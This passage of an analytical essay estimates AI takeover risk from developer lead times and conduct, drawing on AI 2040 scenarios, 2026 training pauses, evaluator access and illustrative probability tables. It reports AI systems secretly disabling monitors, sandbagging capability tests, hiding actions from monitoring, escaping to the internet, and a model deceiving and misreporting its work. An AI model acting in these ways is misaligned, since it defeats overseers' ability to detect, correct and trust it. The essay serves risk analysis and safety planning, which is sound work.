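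Copying also means that a pause would set the United States back less, relative to China, than it seems. Kokotajlo said in his July 2026 interview that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. A Chinese company could still copy what American companies had already built, and would reach that level about as soon as it would have without a pause. It would then have nothing better to copy and would have to continue at its own pace. How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which none of these measurements show.

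A treaty removes the need for a lead, and the time it provides depends on how long the agreement lasts. In the Plan A scenario of *AI 2040*, the United States and China ban rapid automated AI research and check each other's compliance, and other companies and countries are allowed to catch up. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Safety researchers therefore get years while AI is at expert level, which is when they need time most, even though nobody is far ahead.

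If the deal broke down, the delay could make the next stage faster. Kokotajlo points out that the world would have kept building chips during the delay, so developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A tries to prevent this by arranging for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if either side abandons it.

The cause of a long lead also affects what the lead implies about takeover risk. A lead created by a treaty would be evidence that governments took the danger seriously. A long lead could also arise because one company had automated its research, and that company might be moving too fast to understand its own systems. Someone who knows only that the leader is three years ahead needs to consider how likely each cause is, for the same reason that Roger thinks people should consider the likely causes of scheming.

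### How much of a lead anyone would spend

Even a large lead gives no extra time if the people who have it never feel safe enough to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over authoritarian countries, so they should make that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better.

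Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have consistently scored behind American ones on tests, but Americans worry that the tests miss something, or that China's strengths in other areas will soon put it ahead. She thinks many of these worries are misinformed, and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

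Qian is probably right that widening the gap will not settle the question on its own, but uncertainty about the gap is also a sensible reason for caution. If a government believes it is eight months ahead and spends six months on safety, but its true lead is four months, it ends up two months behind. A government that cannot tell whether its lead is four months or eight may therefore spend only two or three on safety. Better measurement could let it spend more, even if its lead stayed the same.

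### What developers can do with time

Suppose a company catches its new model secretly disabling a monitor. Suppose it then needs one month to find out how often and in what circumstances the model does this, two months to work out which part of training produced the behaviour, four months to change that part and retrain the model, and one month to test the result. A single attempt at a fix would take eight months. A company with six months to spend could not finish one attempt, while a company with three years could finish four.

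The company could try a quicker fix, such as training the existing model not to disable monitors. But if the fault lies in the model's goals, this training may teach it only to avoid one way of getting caught. The company would need to study the failure properly to learn whether the quicker fix is enough.

Kokotajlo expects developers to need several such delays on the way to superintelligence. They might change the basic design of their systems more than once, and each change could undo earlier safety work. They might also have to restart some training runs from scratch. If safety features take time to build in, as in his comparison with seat belts, a company could not race at full speed and still be safe, however well it had prepared.

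Developers can also use the time to do safety research with AI. A system that can write code and run experiments might test a hundred versions of a training method while a human team tested five. If it is trustworthy, it might help design the next system, which could then help with the one after that. Kokotajlo puts much of his hope in this process. He doubts that humans working alone could solve the problem even in ten years, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working a hundred times as fast as a human, might plausibly do it in a few years.

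### Why a month buys less when research is fast

AI systems can speed up the research that makes AI more powerful. Suppose the leading developer reaches the point where AI does most of its research, and its progress triples to 42 index points a year for six months. A rival seven months behind has not yet reached that point and continues at 14 points a year. The gap between them grows from about 8 points to about 22, which is twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. But if the rival follows the same path, it will still reach each level seven months after the leader, so the larger gap in points gives the leader no extra time.

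Meanwhile its safety researchers have more to study. The systems they examined at the start of the six months are out of date by the end, and a method that worked on those systems may not work on their successors.

AI labour can speed up safety research too, though perhaps by less. Suppose a safety project used to take twelve months. Eight of those months went on tasks that AI can now do ten times as fast, and four on things it cannot speed up, such as training runs, human checks and managers' decisions. The project now takes 4.8 months. If AI has made capability research five times as fast, what used to be a year's worth of capability progress takes 2.4 months. Two years' worth of progress therefore happens during the project, up from one year's worth before.

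Capability research may not speed up that much, because it also needs training runs and human decisions. If it became only two and a half times as fast, the safety project would keep pace as well as before. People who expect automation to speed up safety research more than capability research therefore have reason to be more optimistic about a short lead. However, a new model's capabilities are usually easier to judge than its safety, so capability research seems easier to leave to AI.

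### Why scheming slows the work

Engineers can usually reproduce a fault and see whether a change removes it. A scheming system tries to prevent this by behaving well whenever it suspects a test, so researchers have to spend time building tests it does not recognise.

Researchers could instead study systems they deliberately trained to scheme, but they would need to find out whether the results apply to systems that came to scheme by accident. That requires more experiments, and the answer may stay uncertain until somebody catches a real schemer.

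Scheming also makes AI labour less useful, because researchers who suspect it have to check every result that could hide sabotage. A team that can check ten results a week gets little benefit from an AI system that produces a hundred, whereas a team that trusted the system could spot-check a few and use the rest. Having a weaker but more trustworthy system do the first check saves effort, at some risk of missing subtle sabotage. P(takeover | scheming) should therefore fall less with each extra month of lead than one would expect from the speed of AI research alone.

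### When to pause

Since AI labour becomes more useful as systems improve, a month's pause late in development may produce more safety research than a month's pause now. But a late pause means running more dangerous systems. The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040* proposes a compromise for a company that has a lead of one to twelve months and whose leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover.

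The company should pause near the capability level at which *handoff* becomes possible. Handoff is when humans leave AI development, safety work and strategy to AI systems. At that level the systems could do this work, but the company would not yet know whether it could trust them. It would use most of its lead to make them trustworthy and get them to do good safety research, then hand over the work when it was satisfied or could wait no longer.

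The company would also keep some of its lead, because after handoff the AI systems would still have to develop safe successors while rivals tried to catch up, and they might need to slow down themselves. If it had a ten-month lead, the company might pause for eight months and leave the other two for its AI systems. If it used all ten, a less careful rival would already have caught up when the AI systems started work.

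The timing depends on the company containing its systems until the pause. If it expected to lose control of them before they reached that level, it would have to pause earlier, although it would get less help from them. A company with a much longer lead could pause both early and late. Continuing past the level makes sense mainly if the company can control stronger systems and get more useful safety research from them. If people cannot check the research any faster, stronger systems increase the danger without much more progress.

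This seems a sensible way to use a short lead, but the company has to recognise when it has reached the right level. If research is moving at several times its normal speed, a company that notices a month late could already be far past that level. A scheming system might also deliberately do badly on tests of its ability, so that the company keeps going for too long.

### How success might depend on time

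Whether a lead is long enough depends on how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months, or even a year, is probably too short. A decade might be enough, but much of it would go towards building AI researchers that people could trust, leaving only the last few years for those researchers to finish the alignment work.

A three-year window is harder to judge on this view, because it would cover the last part of the work but leave little time for what has to come first. Three years should help a great deal if developers can already make fairly trustworthy AI researchers. But if current methods only make systems look trustworthy, developers would probably spend most of that time discovering this.

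These disagreements are easier to compare as a curve showing the chance of success against the years available. For a simple version, suppose each attempt to make a system trustworthy has an independent 20% chance of working. In the first pair of rows below, tests always reveal whether an attempt has worked. In the second pair, each attempt also has a 10% chance of producing a schemer that passes every test, and the developer then stops, wrongly believing the attempt has worked.

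| | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tests, 8 months per attempt | 0% | 20% | 59% | 96% |
| Reliable tests, 4 months per attempt | 20% | 49% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Tests that a schemer can pass, 8 months per attempt | 0% | 20% | 51% | 66% |
| Tests that a schemer can pass, 4 months per attempt | 20% | 44% | 64% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that time helps can disagree about how much. Faster attempts help most when time is short. With tests that a schemer can pass, the chance of success never rises above 67%, because a third of the fixes that appear to work leave an undetected schemer. If attempts are quick, going from three years to ten adds little to the chance of success. Better tests would help more. If the chance of producing an undetected schemer fell from 10% to 2% per attempt, the limit would rise to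 91%.

Real attempts would not be independent, so the curve would probably flatten sooner. If alignment were equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 40% chance of success per attempt, or impossible with any method the developers could think of, the first attempt would still have a 20% chance of working. But with reliable tests and eight months per attempt, the chance of success would reach only about 44% after three years and 50% after ten, since each failure would make the impossible case more likely.

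The current gaps fall at the left end of the curve. The gap of two or three months between companies is too short to complete even one of these attempts, and the gap of six or seven months between countries allows one at most. If alignment takes anywhere near as long as these attempts, a somewhat larger lead over China would reduce takeover risk less than faster and more reliable ways of studying AI systems, or an agreement that gave everyone years to do the work. If alignment needs only a few weeks of careful work at the right moment, current leads are already long enough, and the risk depends mainly on whether the leading developer would use its lead for that work.

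## What makes a developer responsible

The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap describes responsible leaders who would slow down for several months to lower the risk of AI takeover. But these leaders also lean towards carrying on, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chance of beating rivals. According to the roadmap, takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even under such leaders, and real companies will probably behave much less reasonably.

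A company could go further and stop capability work altogether, let its rivals overtake it, and give them what it had learned about safety. The roadmap mentions this option but treats it as very unlikely, because chief executives will push to stay ahead. The rivals might also make poor use of that knowledge. The chance that the leading developer is responsible therefore depends on how much the estimator expects a responsible developer to give up, since far more companies would accept a month's delay than would let their rivals overtake them.

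### Four parts of responsibility

The definition used so far covers only the first of these qualities, and a developer needs all four:

- *willingness to pay*, or how much time, money and advantage its leaders would give up to lower takeover risk;
- *competence*, the ability to find out what is wrong with an AI system and put it right;
- *security*, the ability to stop outsiders from stealing models and to stop the models from getting out;
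- *openness*, or letting outsiders see enough to check what the company claims.

Suppose a company stops work for six months because it suspects its newest model of scheming. This shows that the company is willing to give up a lot for safety, but the pause achieves nothing if its researchers can't find the fault. Even if they can, a rival that steals the faulty model in the second month can use it without waiting for the repair.

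If a company did all its work well but let nobody inspect it, outsiders could not tell that company apart from one that had merely announced a pause. An open company can also be reckless, for example by publishing an honest estimate that its model has a 20% chance of taking over and releasing the model the same day.

A developer's research skill and security may matter more than its willingness to delay, which is the easiest part of responsibility to notice. Suppose one company would spend six months on a repair, with a 30% chance of success and a 40% chance that somebody steals the model in the meantime. Its chance of repairing the model without a theft is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. A second company would spend only three months, but its better researchers and security give it a 40% chance of success and a 10% chance of theft. Its chance of repairing the model without a theft is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

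Competence includes judging how large the risk is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei gives no reason to think he would find out in time. The objection is a good one even if the promise is sincere. A company that would give up everything at a 10% risk of takeover still won't stop if its staff always estimate the risk at 2%.

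### Earlier estimates of what effort is worth

Conduct might matter a lot, judging by estimates Paul Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

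He doubted that the "no effort" assumption was fully coherent. Companies might fix some dangerous faults just to make a good product, which is hard to separate from safety work. Learning that nobody was trying would also be evidence about the world, perhaps that the problem looked easy or that the people in charge were unusually reckless.

The 35-point difference is also more than one responsible company could expect to achieve, because it covers the efforts of every developer, government and researcher. The 15% figure averages over all the levels of effort that Christiano thought possible, so it is not the risk when people try hard. If he had given "no effort" a 10% chance, the risk with at least some effort would be about 11%, and even that figure would cover many feeble attempts.

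Buck Shlegeris's estimate is closer to an estimate of the risk when the developer is responsible. In a talk, he imagined a company called Magma that was about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and that expected someone else's AI to cause a catastrophe if Magma held back. Under the plan he favoured at the time, Magma would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work. It would also try hard to create situations in which a model believed it had a real chance to do something catastrophic, to see whether it would.

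When he published the talk, Shlegeris put the risk of takeover at 10–20% if companies followed that kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He regretted sounding relaxed about this risk, which he called totally unacceptable for companies to impose on the world. He said a developer in Magma's position should put much of its effort into finding an alternative. He thought it plausible that people should aim for enough coordination to reduce the total risk to about 1%, mainly by going slower at the end (for example, automating research over a decade instead of a year) and by finding better arguments for safety than behavioural tests can provide.

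Both men gave these figures as personal judgements, before companies had to decide whether to stop training a model that had broken into somebody else's computers. The figures are more useful for the size of the gaps between them, from 50% to 15% and from perhaps 15% to 1%, than as current estimates. They suggest that ordinary effort removes a lot of the risk but that a lot still remains.

### A promise that depends on the lead

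In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment only if it has a significant lead. In that case, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it has used up the lead.

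This is close to the roadmap's picture of a responsible leader. Anthropic would use up its lead, entirely if necessary, but could then continue even if the risk was still high. Much depends on what counts as a significant lead. When companies are only two or three months apart, Anthropic could plausibly claim that it has one or that it doesn't, and commercial pressure favours saying it doesn't.

### What companies gave up in 2026

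Actual delays are better evidence than policies. The main ones, with the reasons that the companies gave, were:

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | Four months, from February to June | Safety |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking |
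| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deception, and acting beyond its instructions |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Stronger security and alignment |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. OpenAI expected staff to pause any activity that appeared to breach a critical security boundary if they could not rule out a real breach within 30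 minutes.

These sacrifices were real, but OpenAI made them after an embarrassing break-in. A company that pauses after an accident may not pause for a warning that only its own researchers have seen.

The next incident showed that OpenAI's security had not kept up with its willingness to delay training for safety. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training again for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

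Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

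The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a third of a two- or three-month lead. They probably shortened the lead by less than that, because the first covered only some of OpenAI's training. Neither pause shows whether OpenAI would stop for several months if the repair took that long, as the roadmap requires.

Cancelling a model is a different kind of sacrifice. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch in October, but its reasons may have been partly commercial, since customers don't want a model that misreports its work either. Shelving a model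 that customers loved and only OpenAI's alignment researchers distrusted would be stronger evidence about takeover risk.

Cancelling a release also does not necessarily slow research, because a company can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and train with rewards for correct behaviour. A competent developer would look for the cause, but training with those rewards alone might teach the next model to misreport its work more carefully.

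Anthropic's delay of Mythos was the longest in the table. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei cited it in defence of the company's record. Amodei has estimated that the delay lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. This too was a delay in release, so Anthropic gave up customers and revenue, but it burned its lead in the sense used here only if the delay slowed its work on more capable models.

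Anthropic also said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause affected development, but how much depends on the share of training that took place in those environments.

### Six weeks before training

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November comes closer to using up the lead, because it postpones the first stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 employees moved to safety work.

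A complete six-week stop would equal half to two-thirds of a lead of two or three months, but much of the work continued. Earlier in November, METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks of a year and still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old speed.

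Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when training really starts. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, then presented it as a safety measure in November. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since a company can get into legal trouble for false statements to investors, but it doesn't show that the delay was long enough.

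Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may explain little of the rise. If investors do reward caution, a delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would make a painful sacrifice, but there is more reason to hope that companies will delay often.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. The wait addresses the gap left by release delays, but its effect depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, the wait sets Anthropic back by a little over two days. If it doubles the speed of research, the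 setback is a week. The setback therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic will wait alone. Part of the difference may be because Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, but competition is the obvious explanation for the rest. If so, the same leaders would accept a delay several times as long for safety if their rivals had to wait too.

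All of this happened while AI systems were probably too weak to take over. The roadmap depends on leaders being willing to slow down for months when AI is doing most of the research, rivals are close, and each month matters far more than it does now. Conduct in 2026 should make an estimator more confident that leading companies will give up several weeks, but it is only weak evidence that they will give up six months.

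### Letting outsiders look

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. A month later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

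OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in November. Apollo's team of six has four months to study, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice if they did. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

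Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, including Mikita Balesni, the first author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that fear spreads, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less.

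A developer that grants access is not necessarily willing to give up its lead, but access can make a broken promise easier to spot. For example, while Amodei was calling for a slower industry, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's announcements.

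Evaluators may still miss a great deal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the situations tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some evaluators also have other business with the companies they check. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

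The voluntary White House accord of 29 September extends a weaker form of openness to more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed it along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

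If the companies keep to these dates, the accord should improve competence and security at the least careful of them. It gives almost no evidence of how much they would sacrifice for safety, because none of its four layers commits a company to delay a model or give up any of its lead.

### Why conduct and lead are not independent

It is tempting to estimate the chance of a long lead, estimate the chance of a responsible developer, and multiply them. With L for a long lead and R for a responsible leader, the correct product is:

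P(L and R) = P(L) × P(R|L)

P(R|L) can be higher or lower than P(R), because a race affects both which developer gets ahead and what that developer can then do without losing its lead.

Racing tends to select for speed. Suppose two careful and two careless companies compete, and each careless one is three times as likely to lead as each careful one because it skips slow tests. The chance that the leader is careful is then only 25%, although half the companies are careful. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

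Amodei describes an opposing force, which he calls a race to the top. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. If good researchers prefer careful employers, caution can help a company stay ahead. The effect seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to persuade a rival to stop training for six months. Amodei also concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

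The longer a company's lead, the smaller the share of it that caution uses up. A complete six-week stop uses up about two-thirds of a two-month lead, but less than an eighth of a one-year lead. The same managers, with the same values, might therefore refuse to stop in the first case and agree in the second. OpenAI made a related point on 30 November, when it proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people before developers have shown that their safeguards are good enough. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for standards that would let developers be careful without losing ground.

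Delaying a model as a precaution uses up the lead that made the delay possible, so being careful too early can make it less likely that a careful company is ahead when a model schemes. A company three months ahead might delay one model by six weeks and the next by another six. If its third model is the one that schemes, the company has no lead left, and a policy like Anthropic's no longer obliges it to wait. A second company may also have overtaken it by then.

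How quickly this happens depends on what rivals gain from following. Kokotajlo argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a rough idea of how much. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American work. It also suggests that the real gap might hardly change if American companies held new models back for an extra six months.

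This is less comforting for a single American company, because its closest rivals at home can do more of their own research than Chinese companies can. Those rivals would probably lose less when the company held a model back.

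## Combining lead and conduct into scenarios with numbers

Since lead and conduct affect each other, an estimator has to judge them together. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, roughly 40% of whom worked for leading AI companies, to estimate both. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third.

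The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the AI race to have only a small lead and not to slow down unilaterally. *AI 2040* therefore sets out five plans that the United States might follow from about 2029. Each plan combines an amount of time for safety work with an assumption about how people would use that time.

### The five plans

Under Plan D, which requires no decision from anybody, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises a timetable in which AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives in early 2031.

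Under Plan C, the leading company gives up some of its lead. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that this cannot slow AI by more than a few months, because the United States still intends to beat China. In the scenario, the president first spends a year seeking a deal. China insists on checking American data centres itself, the United States refuses, and the talks fail. In a variant called C+, the government slows all American companies by at least two months.

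Plan B adds sabotage. The president merges the main American projects into one that he ultimately controls, and the rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical attacks. Plan B could gain a year or two over Plan D if it did not start a war and the United States spent the extra time on safety. The AI Futures Project worries that a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

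Plan A relies on an agreement to provide time, so nobody needs a long lead. Chip owners declare what they have, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, and new training stops until better checks are ready. Research then restarts in public. By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's centres are exposed to the other's military and a country that broke the deal would expect to lose them. The plan assumes that these arrangements hold for a decade and that regulators use the time well.

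Plan S halts the development of more capable AI for at least a few years. Existing systems keep running, and secret research continues at a tenth of its former speed or less. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be better than Plan A but expects the halt to collapse within about a decade. By then, safety researchers would have made less progress than under Plan A because they would have had no stronger systems to study.

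### The probabilities attached to them

Eli Lifland, one of *AI 2040*'s six authors, estimated how most of these plans would turn out if the United States attempted them from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that five of the six authors gave for each plan happening. The time in the table runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Who slows AI down | Time | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
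|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, by agreement | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | US government, with sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US government, by regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Nobody | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments, indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

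Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Time is only part of the reason, because Plan A lasts six times as long as Plan D, but he expects it to produce a million years of work by safety researchers, compared with 200 years under Plan D.

All five forecasters consider Plan D the most likely. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30% each, Ryan Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. 80,000 Hours gives odds of 5–20% for Plan A or "something like it", and the broader wording may make those odds higher. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Kokotajlo has since discussed why he changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, so both ranges may be out of date.

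Kokotajlo's estimate of roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" given Plan A is also hard to reconcile with the table. Catastrophe normally includes more than takeover, so his figure should be higher than the risk of takeover, but it is lower than both Lifland's 28% and the 19–30% implied by the team's individual estimates. Perhaps he leaves out takeovers that people survive in reasonable comfort, or was imagining a Plan A that governments carry out well. Either way, 15% is not an estimate of P(takeover | Plan A).

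The team disagrees much more about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover under it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. On Kokotajlo's figures, a deal with China would cut the risk by at least 40 percentage points. Greenblatt's 20% is already near the bottom of the team's range for Plan A, so on his figures a deal would barely reduce the risk, if both estimates assume similarly competent leaders. He could still favour the deal as protection against war or dictatorship.

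The figures in the table can be combined into a rough overall estimate. If the middle of each range is the chance that a plan happens, Plans A to D together account for about 90% of futures, and the risk of takeover across them is about 61%. Like the composite of superforecasters' medians, this estimate combines different people's judgements and may not match any one person's view.

On the same figures, Plan A accounts for fewer than a fifth of the futures in which humans keep control. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi attributes a similar view to Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of *AI 2040*. On this account, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that a large share of the good outcomes will come without one. He objects to campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally because he thinks such campaigns make good outcomes without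 a pause less likely.

Other figures from the team are for different outcomes. According to Qubit, the team's members put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10–30%. In *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, gcoleman86 presents Kokotajlo's 70% as the odds of extinction, but then explains that it includes near-extinction. Much of the difference between the two figures could come from this broader definition, rather than from Kokotajlo being far gloomier than his colleagues.

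In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano puts the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip in a race where people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is well below Lifland's 75% for Plan D and almost the same as the 50% he himself gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort. He now thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

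In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. In August 2026 the team suggested that it may be better to regulate American companies first and then seek an international agreement. One option would reserve about 70% of the companies' computing power for serving customers and about 25% for safety work that outsiders can see. Another would let companies automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Plan C+ could then lead to Plan A, so an estimator would have to assign such a future to one of the two plans to avoid counting it twice.

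### A tree with four branches

Sorting futures by lead and conduct avoids this problem, because each future falls into exactly one branch regardless of how it came about. Here a lead counts as long if the people in charge could delay for at least a year without falling behind, either because they are that far ahead or because their rivals have agreed to wait. They count as responsible if they would accept a delay of several months to lower the risk of takeover.

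A successful Plan A belongs in the branch with a long lead and responsible developers, and a well-run Plan C belongs in the branch with a short lead and responsible developers. Sabotage without a slowdown could produce a long lead that nobody uses for safety. Plan D usually means a short lead and irresponsible leaders. The inputs below are invented, and they are based on the assumption that scheming is less likely when developers have the time and the will to correct their training methods.

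| Lead and conduct | Weight | Chance of scheming | Takeover risk with scheming | Takeover risk without scheming | Risk in this branch | Points added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, responsible | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6.6% | 0.66 |
| Short, responsible | 35% | 35% | 55% | 5% | 22.5% | 7.88 |
| Long, not responsible | 5% | 40% | 60% | 8% | 28.8% | 1.44 |
| Short, not responsible | 50% | 45% | 80% | 10% | 41.5% | 20.75 |

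For the last branch, the risk is:

0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.36 + 0.055 = 0.415

Half of all futures have a short lead and irresponsible leaders, so this branch adds 20.75 percentage points to the total. Adding up the last column gives an overall takeover risk of about 31%, two-thirds of which comes from this branch.

The tree also gives the probabilities that earlier sections discussed one at a time. AI systems scheme in about 39% of futures, takeover follows in 68% of those, and the risk without scheming is 7%. Averaging the four branches' takeover risks given scheming by the branch weights alone would give 65% instead of 68%, because schemers appear more often where safeguards are weaker, as Fabien Roger pointed out. His correction is small here because the chance of scheming is similar in the two largest branches.

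Treating lead and conduct as independent would also make little difference to the total. Leads are long in 15% of futures and leaders are responsible in 45%, so multiplying the two would put 6.75% of futures in the best branch instead of 10%. The share in the worst branch would fall too, so the total would still be about 31%. But the estimate of how often humanity gets both a long lead and responsible leaders would be about a third too low.

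### Which inputs move the answer

Write *w* for a branch's weight, *s* for its chance of scheming, and *a* and *b* for its takeover risks with and without scheming. The branch contributes:

w × (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

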